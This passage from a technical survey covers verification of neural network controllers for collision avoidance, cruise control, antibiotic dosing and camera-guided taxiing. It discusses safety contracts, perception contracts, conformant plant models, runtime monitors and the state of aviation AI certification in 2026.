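The times for the refuted networks include listing every region with a violation; the first violation turned up after 2 to 83 minutes. In one violation, the pilot is already climbing as advised when the network reverses its advice and orders a descent, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. For "do not climb", the linear approximation alone produced false counterexamples, and the proof succeeded only because Mosaic could rule them out.

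The two proofs are narrower than they appear in the table. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found violations for these two networks too. Following earlier work, they also did not check the advisory "clear of conflict", so a network that always gave it would pass.

The third system, an airship avoiding obstacles in gusty wind, shows why a good test record can mislead. The trained network flew the airship for 30,000 time steps without a crash. N3V then found that the network could choose unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, and identified 72 regions with concrete violations in 4.1 hours. The tests used random wind, which hardly ever produces the sequences of gusts that expose the fault.

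### Comparison with closed-loop tools

Teuber and colleagues also ran four closed-loop tools on the larger cruise control network, using only 0.009% of the states that N3V had covered. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, which is one control period. CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR returned "unknown" in every configuration tried. N3V took 124 seconds to analyse the retrained network over the full range, and its proof holds for unlimited time.

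N3V received an invariant and an envelope that people had already worked out, while the other tools started with only the equations and the network, so this doesn't mean that N3V is the better tool for any given loop. CORA and JuliaReach do prove the five-second cruise control benchmark in ARCH-COMP, which has a different plant and a much smaller initial set.

A second experiment is more informative because Teuber and colleagues gave NNV the same invariant and used it to check whether any run leaves that invariant. NNV could only approximate the invariant's curved boundary with straight pieces. If the approximation included states outside the invariant, some runs from them were bound to be unsafe, so the researchers had to leave out a strip along the boundary, where mistakes are most likely. With one choice of settings, NNV "verified" even the original network, which was known to crash. This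 happened because the check left out the dangerous states, not because NNV miscalculated.

General-purpose solvers did no better with the exact polynomial condition. dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT had not finished after 12 hours, and Z3 returned "unknown".

The largest networks N3V has verified have 270 ReLU units, far fewer than the image classifiers in VNN-COMP. But a robustness query covers a small box around one image, whereas a contract has to hold over the controller's whole operating range.

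### A controller for antibiotic doses

Vancomycert, by Sirman and colleagues, applies a compositional proof outside transport. Its network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The body is modelled as a single volume $V_d$, which absorbs the drug at the rate $k_a$ and eliminates it at the rate $k_e$. At time $t$ after a dose $D$, the concentration from that dose is

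$$\frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t}-e^{-k_a t}\right).$$

It rises to a peak and then falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so one can write it as $mD$, with a constant $m$ for each patient. If $c$ is the concentration when the network decides, the contract is

$$c+m\,N(c,\dots)\ \le\ C_{safe},$$

where the dots stand for temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

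Suppose the rates are 1 and 0.1 per hour and the volume is 50 litres. A 500 mg dose then raises the concentration by at most 7.7 mg per litre, about two and a half hours later. If the limit is 20 mg per litre, the network may give this dose when the concentration is 12 mg per litre but not when it is 13.

The proof for all time is an induction over the doses, assuming that the interval between doses is at least the time a dose takes to peak. When the network makes its next decision, every earlier dose is past its peak, so its contribution can only fall. If the new dose fits under the limit now, the total stays under the limit until the following decision. The exponentials appear only in the plant's half of the proof, and the network's half is linear in $c$ and the dose.

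Sirman and colleagues write the contract once, in a specification language called Vehicle. Vehicle translates the contract into queries for Marabou, which checks the network, and into a statement for the proof assistant Rocq, which checks the induction. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units.

Two gaps remain. The Rocq proof takes Marabou's result as an axiom, so an error in Marabou or in the translation would invalidate the theorem. Sirman and colleagues hope to replace the axiom with a proof that Rocq can check. The published theorem's formula for the total concentration also counts only the doses that the controller gives, not any drug already in the blood at the start. The same induction should cover this amount, since it only declines.

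### Contracts between several controllers

Contracts can also connect several controllers. Suppose that the obstacle is another car, which drives at speed $w$ and cannot brake harder than 8 m/s². Even if it brakes fully, it travels another $w^2/16$ before it stops. The invariant for the car behind becomes $g\ge(v^2-w^2)/16$, and its network may coast only if

$$g\ \ge\ \frac{v^2-w^2}{16}+vT.$$

If both cars drive at 30 m/s and the control period is 0.1 s, a gap of 3 m is enough, compared with 59.25 m for a stationary obstacle.

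In a row of ten such cars, a joint analysis would have to track ten positions, ten speeds and the decisions of every network at once. With contracts, each network needs only its own check, with the three inputs $g$, $v$ and $w$. If all the cars use the same network, a single check covers the whole row. Each car assumes that the car in front will not stop faster than its brakes can stop it. The brakes guarantee this unless the car in front hits something and stops more abruptly.

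### The cost of an invariant

These methods all need a suitable invariant, and for most systems none is available. The braking car has an obvious candidate. For the aircraft, Teuber and colleagues could build on years of work by others, and Sirman and colleagues say their proof was possible because they found an invariant that is linear in the network's inputs and outputs. They also warn that deriving and proving such properties is time-consuming. Training a certificate automates the search, but so far this has been done only for systems with a few state variables.

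A safe network can also fail its contract. Suppose a network brakes from 60 m but mistakenly coasts at gaps from 56.25 m up to 57 m when the speed is above 29.5 m/s. With a period of 0.1 s, a car that approaches from far away at 30 m/s gets its first reading below 60 m between 57 and 60 m. It brakes, and by the next reading its speed is 29.2 m/s, too slow to trigger the fault. The contract still fails, because $S$ contains the states where the fault occurs.

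A smaller invariant solves the problem. If $S$ also excludes gaps below 57 m at speeds above 29.5 m/s, this network never takes the car from a remaining state to an excluded one by the next reading, so it passes. But the engineer can't tell from the failed check alone whether to repair the network or look for a better invariant. Simulating the loop from its real initial states can help them decide.

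A verification tool's limitations can also make a contract stricter than the system requires. Marabou could not handle one of the strict inequalities in Vancomycert's queries, so Sirman and colleagues required the network to give almost no drug once the concentration reaches 99% of the limit, although a small dose would still be safe.

A safety contract also doesn't require the controller to be useful. A car that always brakes satisfies the braking contract, and a network that rarely gives the antibiotic satisfies Vancomycert's contract. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because they trained it only to demonstrate the method.

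### Component or system?

A check on the network alone can prove the whole system safe when the property it checks is a contract derived from an analysis of the plant. This addresses the objection to component-level verification that properties such as local robustness have no proven connection to the system's safety. The distinction between component-level and system-level verification is even less clear for files like those in cersyve, where a network verifier analyses the plant and the network as one function.

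The choice between a contract and closed-loop reachability is largely practical. Reachability needs no invariant and can exploit a narrow set of initial states, but each proof covers one network and usually a limited time. With a contract, most of the work goes into analysing the plant, and engineers can reuse that analysis. Teuber and colleagues analysed their cruise control model once and applied the same formulas to every network, including the retrained one. If the brakes change, the contract must change too. With braking at 4 m/s², the car may coast at 30 m/s only if the gap is at least 115.5 m, and network B fails this new contract even though its weights are the same.

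## What can be proved when the network's input is a camera image?

The controllers in the closed-loop proofs so far read the plant's state directly, as a few numbers such as a gap and a speed. A network that steers by camera receives thousands of pixel values instead, and these depend on the weather, the light and the paint on the road as well as on the state. One step of the loop then has the form

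$$x_{k+1}=f\big(x_k,\ N(h(x_k,w_k))\big),$$

where $f$ is the plant's motion over one control period, $N$ is the network together with any control rule that follows it, and $h$ is the camera, which turns the state $x_k$ and the surroundings $w_k$ into an image.

Engineers often have usable equations for $f$ and know every weight in $N$, but they have no equation for $h$. A closed-loop tool needs one to determine which images can occur in a set of states, so that it can bound the network's output over that set. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead", which does not define a set mathematically. Geometric camera models can describe simple scenes accurately, but Cai and colleagues consider them unsuitable for complex ones.

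### Robustness to small pixel changes

Local robustness can be stated without $h$, using only some photographs and a limit $\varepsilon$ on the change to each pixel. A proof of it covers every image within $\varepsilon$ of those photographs, but these are few of the images that a camera will return. If $\varepsilon$ is one brightness level out of 255, for example, a cloud that dims the scene by 10% changes a pixel of brightness 200 by 20 levels. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that pixel noise also fails to represent skid marks on a runway. (This is not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) Moving the aircraft one metre to the left also changes the picture, and the proof for the first photograph doesn't apply to the new one.

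### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Sydney Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network, the generator of a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). The generator $g(x,z)$ produces an image from the state $x$ and latent variables $z$, which represent everything else that varies. During training, another network is trained to distinguish generated images from the training images, which leads the generator to produce plausible ones. The combination $N(g(x,z))$ is an ordinary network with few inputs, so the closed-loop methods described earlier apply to it.

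The test case is an aircraft that taxies at 5 m/s, guided by a camera on its wing. The state consists of the distance $p$ from the centreline and the heading error $\theta$. Once per second, a network estimates both from the image, and a rule sets the steering angle to $-0.74\,\hat p-0.44\,\hat\theta$ degrees, where $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ are the estimates in metres and degrees. The combined network has four inputs, namely $p$, $\theta$ and two latent variables that each range from −0.8 to 0.8.

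To make the proof feasible, the researchers reduced the colour images of 200 × 360 pixels (216,000 values) to greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels (128 values). They also replaced their first generator with a smaller network that imitates it. They then applied the cell method described earlier, with a grid of 128 × 128 cells.

Cai and colleagues found two causes of unnecessary over-approximation in this method. It keeps only the range of the steering angle in each cell, so it loses the link between state and command. It also rounds the reachable set up to whole cells after every step. To preserve the link, they analysed the plant together with the generator and the network, using star sets and a linearised plant with a bound on the error. To round less often, they joined two control periods into one larger network. For an aircraft that starts within 10 m and 10 degrees of the centreline, all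 three versions show that it converges to a region around the centre, but the size of the region differs:

| Method | Cells reachable from a single cell after two steps | Cells in the final region, of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney Katz and colleagues | 55 | 661 |
| Link preserved, one period at a time | 40 | 383 |
| Link preserved, two periods at a time | 25 | 240 |

The second test was an emergency braking system whose images have 24 times as many pixel values as those in the taxiing test. In one version, the generator and controller together have eight convolutional layers. In the other, they have 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, the main component of a transformer. According to Cai and colleagues, nobody had attempted reachability analysis of a control loop with self-attention layers before.

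When the analysis advanced one period at a time, with 20 readings per second, the method could not prove any state safe for the convolutional version, even at 60 m from the obstacle and almost zero speed. Each cell is 0.6 m long, and at 0.3 m/s the car moves 1.5 cm per period. A car near the edge of its cell crosses into the next one, so the method treats that whole cell as reachable. After 99 periods, about five seconds, the computed set reaches the obstacle, although the real car has moved at most 1.5 m.

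Joining three periods helped a great deal. The researchers proved 2,669 of 10,000 cells safe. Simulations found collisions from another 3,463, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided. With 10 readings per second instead of 20, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, although simulations found slightly more unsafe cells. The transformer version had an undecided share of 7.8% at the same rate of 10 readings per second.

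These proofs cover every image that the generator can produce within the chosen range of latent variables. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee safety in the real world. In the braking test, four latent variables could each vary by only ±0.01. Sydney Katz and colleagues propose a recall metric that estimates how much of the variety of plausible images the generator captures. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues' proof for taxiing with continuous steering has the same limit because it also relies on an image generator.

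Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state exactly what would carry such a proof over to the real camera. For every state $x$ and all surroundings $w$, there must be some $z$ with

$$\|h(x,w)-g(x,z)\|\le\varepsilon.$$

If this holds, verifying the loop for every image within $\varepsilon$ of a generated one is enough, because those images include the real ones. The generator accounts for large changes such as lighting, and a robustness check around each generated image accounts for the remaining differences.

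Nobody can prove the condition because it involves $h$. Ma and colleagues test it by searching for the latent variables that best reproduce each image in a test set, and the average squared error falls quickly as they add latent variables. But the theorem requires a bound on the largest error. Suppose a generator never draws skid marks, and one changes 3 of an image's 128 pixels by half the brightness range. The mean squared error is only 0.006, but those three pixels may be the ones that cause the network to make a mistake.

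### Perception contracts

Instead of imitating the images, one can describe how wrong the network's estimate may be. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, replace the camera and the perception network with a function $M$ that assigns a set of possible estimates to each state. In later work this function is called a perception contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions, where $S$ is an invariant set of safe states:

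- Conformance: in every state in $S$ and all permitted surroundings, the real estimate is in $M(x)$.
- Correctness: from every state in $S$, each estimate in $M(x)$ leads to a command that keeps the system in $S$.

The halving example shows how the second condition determines $M$. Let the next state be $x-0.5y$, where $y$ is a camera's estimate of $x$, and let $x$ have to stay in $[-1,1]$. Then $y$ must be between $2x-2$ and $2x+2$. The largest interval centred on the true value is therefore

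$$M(x)=\big[\,x-(2-|x|),\ x+(2-|x|)\,\big].$$

The estimate may be wrong by up to 2 in the middle of the range and by up to 1 at the edges. So a network with quite large errors can be good enough, and the contract shows where accuracy matters most.

Hsieh and colleagues construct contracts in a similar way. They run the perception network on simulated images with known states and use linear regression to find the centre of its estimates in each part of the state space. They then analyse the control program to find the largest set around each centre that keeps the system safe. Finally, they insert $M$ into the control software and confirm its safety with CBMC, a verifier for C programs. They applied the method to a car that keeps its lane and a robot that drives along rows of corn.

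The size of the perception network hardly matters, because the method uses only the network's inputs and outputs. The lane-keeping car uses LaneNet, which takes colour images of 512 × 256 pixels. Each image has about 3,000 times as many values as an image in the taxiing proofs.

The argument has two halves, as in the braking contract, but no verifier can check the network's half because nobody can specify the set of images to verify. Researchers therefore have to test conformance on samples. Hsieh and colleagues write that the verification problem is "now shifted" to showing that $M$ describes the real perception system, and they offer statistical evidence rather than a proof. The match exceeded 90% under some conditions and was poor in certain parts of the state space. Even a 90% match leaves some estimates outside the contract, and in the halving example a single estimate of 2.5 at $x=0$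 sends the state to −1.25.

Miao and colleagues use contracts while the car is driving. Their method learns from data which states could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. If the estimated gap is 70 m and may be wrong by up to 12 m, the car behaves as if the gap were 58 m.

Miao and colleagues tested the correction in simulation on 45 scenarios in which a car with vision-based cruise control had violated its safety requirement. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, and in the corrected scenarios the journey took 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 failures to violations of conformance. Because they selected scenarios that had already gone wrong, 12 in 45 is not a failure rate for ordinary driving, but the failures do show that conformance, the untested half of the argument, can fail in practice.

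### Bounded errors and Hamilton-Jacobi analysis

A simpler contract uses the same error bound for every state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that the controller $\pi$ receives $x+e$ instead of the true state $x$, where $e$ can be any error within fixed limits. It then calculates the effect of the most harmful sequence of errors.

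Let $l(x)$ be positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones, for example the distance to the edge of the runway. The value function is the lowest $l$ that the errors can bring about between time $t$ and the end of the analysis, $T$:

$$V(x,t)=\min_{e(\cdot)}\ \min_{t\le\tau\le T}\ l(x(\tau)).$$

If $V$ is positive, no permitted errors can make the system unsafe. Without other disturbances, $V$ solves the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

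$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\min_e \nabla V\cdot f(x,\pi(x+e)),\ \ l(x)-V\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=l(x),$$

where $f$ now gives the rate of change of the state. A program starts from $l$ at time $T$ and works backwards on a grid of states, choosing the most harmful error at each point.

For example, suppose the plant $x'=u$ with $u=-(x+e)$ is unsafe once $|x|$ reaches 1, so $l=1-|x|$. A constant error of size $\bar e$ moves the state from 0 to $\bar e(1-e^{-t})$ after $t$ seconds. With $\bar e=0.5$, the state stays below 0.5. With $\bar e=1.5$, it passes 1 after 1.1 s and reaches 1.30 after 2 s, so $V$ is −0.30 for a horizon of 2 s.

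Lin and colleagues also analysed taxiing, with practically the same steering rule applied continuously. They measured the perception network's errors on test images from a flight simulator and set the error limits to cover a chosen share of them. If the errors stay within limits that cover up to 99.68% of those observed, an aircraft that starts on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 s. With limits that cover 99.7%, the original controller fails, but other values for its two steering gains remain safe.

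The proof does not cover the remaining 0.32%. If they occurred independently and the camera took one reading per second, about 6% of 20-second runs would contain at least one. Most of these runs would probably still end safely, because the proof allows for the most harmful error at every moment, while real errors partly cancel. But large errors may come in clusters, since a shadow that causes one in the first image is likely to be in the next. The limits describe a simulator's images, so applying them to a real runway requires a further assumption.

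The method can be much less conservative than propagating sets. For a small rover with a neural controller and one obstacle, Lin and colleagues found that NNV's set of potentially unsafe states had 1.9 to 3.2 times the volume of theirs. The disadvantage is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Three variables with 101 points each give about a million grid points, which took at most two seconds on a GPU, but six variables would give about a trillion.

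### Probabilities estimated from data

A fixed limit on perception error only separates possible errors from impossible ones, whereas a probabilistic model also includes how often each error occurs. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces perception in an aircraft taxiing system with a probabilistic model estimated from data. This kind of analysis gives the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, rather than a proof that it cannot.

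Failure probabilities are hard to estimate, partly because a network's errors may not be independent. Suppose the aircraft leaves the taxiway if the network mistakes left for right three times in a row, and the network made this mistake on one of 1,000 test images. If the errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is one in a billion. But if they are caused by a wet patch that stays in view for all three readings, the probability is closer to one in a thousand. Rare errors are also hard to measure. Even if the network had made no mistakes on the 1,000 images, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level.

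Ma and colleagues restrict probability to the starting states, which are easier to sample than surroundings. They draw $N$ starting states at random and try to prove each one safe for every image that their generator can produce. If they succeed for a share $s$ of them, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the probability that a random start is safe is at least

$$s-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

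They used $N=2{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, which makes the square root 0.03, so even a perfect score guarantees only 97%. One of their four test systems was a real model car in a miniature city, for which they adapted the generator with 400 labelled photographs. The guarantee still assumes that the generator comes within $\varepsilon$ of every real image.

### Searching for misclassifications that matter

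Falsification avoids these assumptions because it looks for failures instead of trying to prove safety. Searching all possible images is infeasible, and most misclassifications are harmless, so Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia split the search into two steps, a method called compositional falsification. They first analyse the system with an idealised classifier to find the situations in which a wrong answer would lead to a violation. They then search only those situations for images that the real network misclassifies.

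Suppose a car brakes fully, and keeps braking, once its camera network detects an obstacle less than 80 m away. It drives at 30 m/s, takes a reading every 0.1 s, and needs 56.25 m to stop. It would crash if the network never detected the obstacle, but with a perfect detector it starts braking with at least 77 m left. Each missed reading means the car starts braking 3 m later, so six misses in a row are always harmless, but seven can cause a crash. At 15 m/s, a crash would take at least 43 misses in a row. A search for failures can therefore ignore slow driving and obstacles beyond 80 m, and look for a scene in which the network misses the obstacle seven times in a row at high speed.

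Hsieh and colleagues describe VerifAI, a toolkit from Seshia's group, as a framework for analysing closed-loop systems with learned perception. It searches for violations by simulation and fuzz testing, which runs the system on many varied inputs, and it can add the failures it finds to the training data.

Random searches can miss unsafe states that Hamilton-Jacobi analysis identifies. Lin and colleagues simulated their rover with a conventional controller, running 10,000 simulations with random errors from each starting state, and still missed many of these states.

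A search that finds a failure proves more about the real camera, provided that the images are real. If the network overlooks a car in seven consecutive photographs from the vehicle's own camera, the misclassification is certain, and only the model of the vehicle's brakes and motion is open to question. If the scene is rendered, the renderer may be at fault, just as a generator may be.

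## How far does a closed-loop proof hold for the real machine?

Other parts of a control loop besides cameras also lack exact equations. Every closed-loop proof is about a model, so it holds for the real machine only if the model includes every behavior the machine can have.

### Assumptions in published proofs

Braking network B, from the earlier examples, stops in time only if its control period and the brake delay add up to at most 0.125 s. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) tested a real car brake whose hydraulic unit takes 0.14 s to respond. With that delay, B would hit the obstacle even if it read the gap continuously. The car would travel 4.2 m at 30 m/s before it began to slow, leaving 55.8 m, slightly less than it needs to stop. Proofs often ignore such delays.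 Clavière and colleagues, for example, assume in their ACAS Xu analysis that the aircraft's turn rate changes the instant a command takes effect, and they call this assumption common but not quite realistic.

Other models include an explicit error term. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) searches control software for faults with physical consequences. It models the plant as a neural network plus a bounded error, and the bound "is assumed to be given". It discards groups of behaviours once it has proved them safe, so if the bound is too small, it may discard a real fault.

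The ACAS Xu analysis also fixes the aircraft's speeds at 700 and 600 ft/s, and Bak and Tran found collisions at other speeds. In the analysis, the intruder always flies straight. If it turned at 3 degrees per second, it would be about 1,500 ft to the side of that path after 10 s, three times the collision radius.

The time horizon of 20 s is an estimate of how long an encounter lasts, and some encounters last longer. Suppose the ownship first detects the intruder 8,000 ft away, 60 degrees to the right of its nose, on a heading 31 degrees to the left of its own. These values are within the analysis's initial set. If neither aircraft turned, they would first come within 500 ft of each other after 20.9 s. The networks may well prevent this collision, but an analysis that ends at 20 s would not detect it if they didn't.

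### Enlarging a model until it covers the recordings

Engineers usually fit a model by minimising its average error. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) points out that this puts no limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model, and a safety proof needs such a limit.

Reachset conformance states what the proof requires. A model is reachset-conformant if, for every permitted starting state and series of inputs,

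$$\mathcal{Y}_k(\text{machine})\ \subseteq\ \mathcal{Y}_k(\text{model})\qquad\text{at every time step } k,$$

where $\mathcal{Y}_k$ is the set of outputs that are possible at step $k$. If the model's set contains no unsafe output, then neither does the machine's.

In the brake study, Lützow and colleagues build such a model in three steps:

1. They start with an ordinary model that predicts a single trajectory.
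2. They add unknown terms to its equations, for example to the pressure and the friction, each with an adjustable limit.
3. They use linear programming to choose limits that keep the predicted sets small while covering every recorded measurement.

Suppose a model predicts a position of 0.50 and three recordings give 0.47, 0.51 and 0.52. If we add an unknown term $w$ to the prediction, the smallest limit that covers all three recordings is $|w|\le 0.03$.

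The brake recordings cover eight conditions, including a wet disc, a corroded disc and several temperatures. No single ordinary model fitted them all well. A conformant model calibrated on six of the recordings also covered the other two.

A finite number of recordings can refute conformance but never prove it. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states that conformance can be checked only for the given samples. A ninth recording, perhaps made with oil on the disc, might fall outside the predicted sets.

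The right form of conformance also depends on the specification. Suppose a machine's output at two successive readings is either 1 and 1 or −1 and −1, whereas the model produces 1 and −1 or −1 and 1. At each reading, the possible outputs of both are 1 and −1, so the model is reachset-conformant. A proof that the model's output never exceeds 1 therefore carries over to the machine. The model's output also always changes sign between readings, but a proof of this doesn't carry over because the machine's output never does. Requirements that link different times need trace conformance, meaning that the model can reproduce every complete output sequence of the machine.

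Engineers can also measure components separately. Lützow and colleagues prove that if each component's model is reachset-conformant, so is the model that results from connecting them, including in a feedback loop. Conformance therefore carries over from the components to the system, unlike local robustness. The researchers tested the result by joining a neural network model of the hydraulic unit to a separate friction model. The combined model covered all the recordings, but its predicted sets were wider than those of a model calibrated on the whole brake at once.

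### Probabilities from recorded runs

Engineers can use recorded runs to bound a probability even without a usable plant model. Suppose they record 99 braking runs and measure how close each comes to the obstacle. If the next run is exchangeable with these, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely, then each run is equally likely to be the closest. The chance that the next run comes closer than all 99 earlier ones is therefore at most 1%.

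Conformal prediction uses this kind of ranking argument to choose the size of a prediction set. Lützow and colleagues note a strong connection between it and their own method, for which they prove a similar bound. If they calibrate $p$ parameters on $n$ exchangeable recordings, the probability that a new run stays inside the predicted sets throughout is on average at least

$$1-\frac{p}{n+1}.$$

The average is over all possible sets of recordings, so an unlucky set can give a lower probability. The bound also requires some technical conditions on the calibration.

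The brake model has six adjustable limits and six calibration recordings. Even if all the conditions hold, the formula guarantees only 14%. A 99% guarantee with six limits would take 599 recordings. For the hydraulic unit's neural network model, with 18 limits and eight recordings, the result is below zero, so there is no guarantee. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that their data is enough to demonstrate the method but not to give a useful guarantee. All eight hydraulic unit recordings also used the same commanded pressure, so they are poor evidence about gentler or harder braking.

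A design change can break exchangeability too. When the researchers doubled a gain in the pressure controller, the pressure rose faster and went outside the old model's predicted sets between 0.2 and 0.4 s. They enlarged the model until it covered the new run, but a single run of the changed system cannot support a new guarantee. Before any new data exists, engineers can widen the limits by a margin based on judgement, but this gives no statistical guarantee either.

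Such probabilities fall far short of the requirements for the most critical aviation functions. Clavière and colleagues quote a typical requirement that a catastrophic failure have a probability below $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. With one parameter and one-hour recordings, the formula would require about a billion hours of data, or 114,000 years of flying. Recorded data can show that a model is reasonable, but most of the argument that a system meets such a requirement has to come from other sources.

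### Missed deadlines

The proof by Clavière and colleagues assumes that the controller always finishes within one period, which may be false on a shared processor. The deviation bounds of Xu and colleagues allow for missed deadlines, but only in a limited pattern, such as no more than one in a row.

Checking every pattern is impossible over a long run, because 150 periods have up to $2^{150}$ patterns of hits and misses. Their most precise method follows every permitted pattern exactly for a short stretch. If two misses in a row are forbidden, a stretch of 16 periods has 2,584 permitted patterns. The method then encloses the resulting states in convex sets and starts the next stretch from those sets. It keeps a separate set for runs that have just missed a deadline, so it doesn't continue them with a second miss.

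One of their examples is an autonomous racing car whose controller runs every 20 ms and whose steering command is zero after a miss. The permitted deviation is 0.01:

| Misses allowed in a row | Stable? | Bound on the deviation | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.0070 | Proved |
| 2 | Yes | 0.0169 | Not proved |

The car is stable in both cases, so a stability proof would not distinguish them. The second result doesn't show that two misses are dangerous, because the bound may be too high. Both results are for a linear model of a car driving almost straight, so that model's errors affect them too.

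Xu and colleagues also have a faster method based on random sampling. It starts from a guessed bound, simulates random patterns and raises the bound whenever a pattern exceeds it. In a small example, the bound rose from 0.0482 to 0.3157. The method accepts a bound once a statistical test indicates that a random pattern is very likely to stay within it, but a rare pattern could still exceed it by a lot. Xu and colleagues therefore use sampling only to find a promising schedule for the processor, and then verify that schedule without sampling.

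### Handing over to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance checks safety during operation. A monitor switches control to a simpler, verified controller when it can no longer establish that the main controller is safe.

For the braking car, the monitor can apply the contract described earlier. It leaves braking to the network as long as the car could coast for another period and still stop, and otherwise it brakes fully. Network A brakes too late on its own, but with the monitor the car would stop in time. Proving this would not require verifying A, since the proof concerns only the monitor and the brakes.

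The monitor still depends on the plant model, since its rule assumes that the brakes respond at once. With a control period of 0.1 s and a brake delay of 0.14 s, the monitor could let the car coast at 59.25 m, and braking might then begin only at about 52 m, too late to stop from 30 m/s. A second check could compare the measured deceleration with the model's prediction. But a simpler controller can't help if this check first detects weak brakes during an emergency stop, so the monitor has to detect a false assumption while a safe action is still available.

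Checking this rule takes almost no time. Where no such rule is known, the monitor can compute a short-horizon reachable set from the current state, but it has to finish before the next decision. In the 2026 competition's cruise control problem, the controller acts every 0.1 s, and computing reachable sets for five seconds of driving took immrax 0.1 s and CORA 3.2 s. These times are a rough guide. A monitor would start from a much smaller set and could look a shorter time ahead, which should reduce them, but a car's computer is also likely to be slower than the competition's server.

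### Aviation certification in late 2026

Aircraft developers still start from the two standards described earlier, ARP-4754A for systems and DO-178C for software. The standards body SAE International has since revised ARP-4754A as ARP4754B and published the *AIR4757 ARP4754B Clarification Notice* in June 2026.

At the system level, the evidence includes safety assessments that use methods such as fault trees, which trace a failure back to combinations of causes. At the software level, developers must link every function to a documented requirement and test it. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, the evidence must also cover equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

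Trained networks often lack a complete requirement. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that regulators have to assess a network's training data and validation methods as well as its software. Developers must also establish the network's limits, including the conditions under which it becomes less reliable.

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for this purpose, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* explains that the standard's core is a development process for machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International (2025) expected to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

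The first version of the standard will cover only networks that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, according to The Air Current. The ACAS Xu networks appear to qualify, since they imitate lookup tables and do not change in flight. The first version would not cover controllers trained by reinforcement learning, such as one of the two in the navigation benchmark. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning by the end of June 2027.

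The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting rules in parallel. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025. It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. EASA's guidance is further along than its rules, since its June 2026 concept paper already includes reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

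In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

A closed-loop proof could support the system-level part of a certification case if its assumptions become requirements on other items. For network B, the brake supplier and the developers of the onboard computer would have to show that the control period plus the brake delay never exceeds 0.125 s. The brake on the test bench would fail that requirement because its delay alone is 0.14 s.
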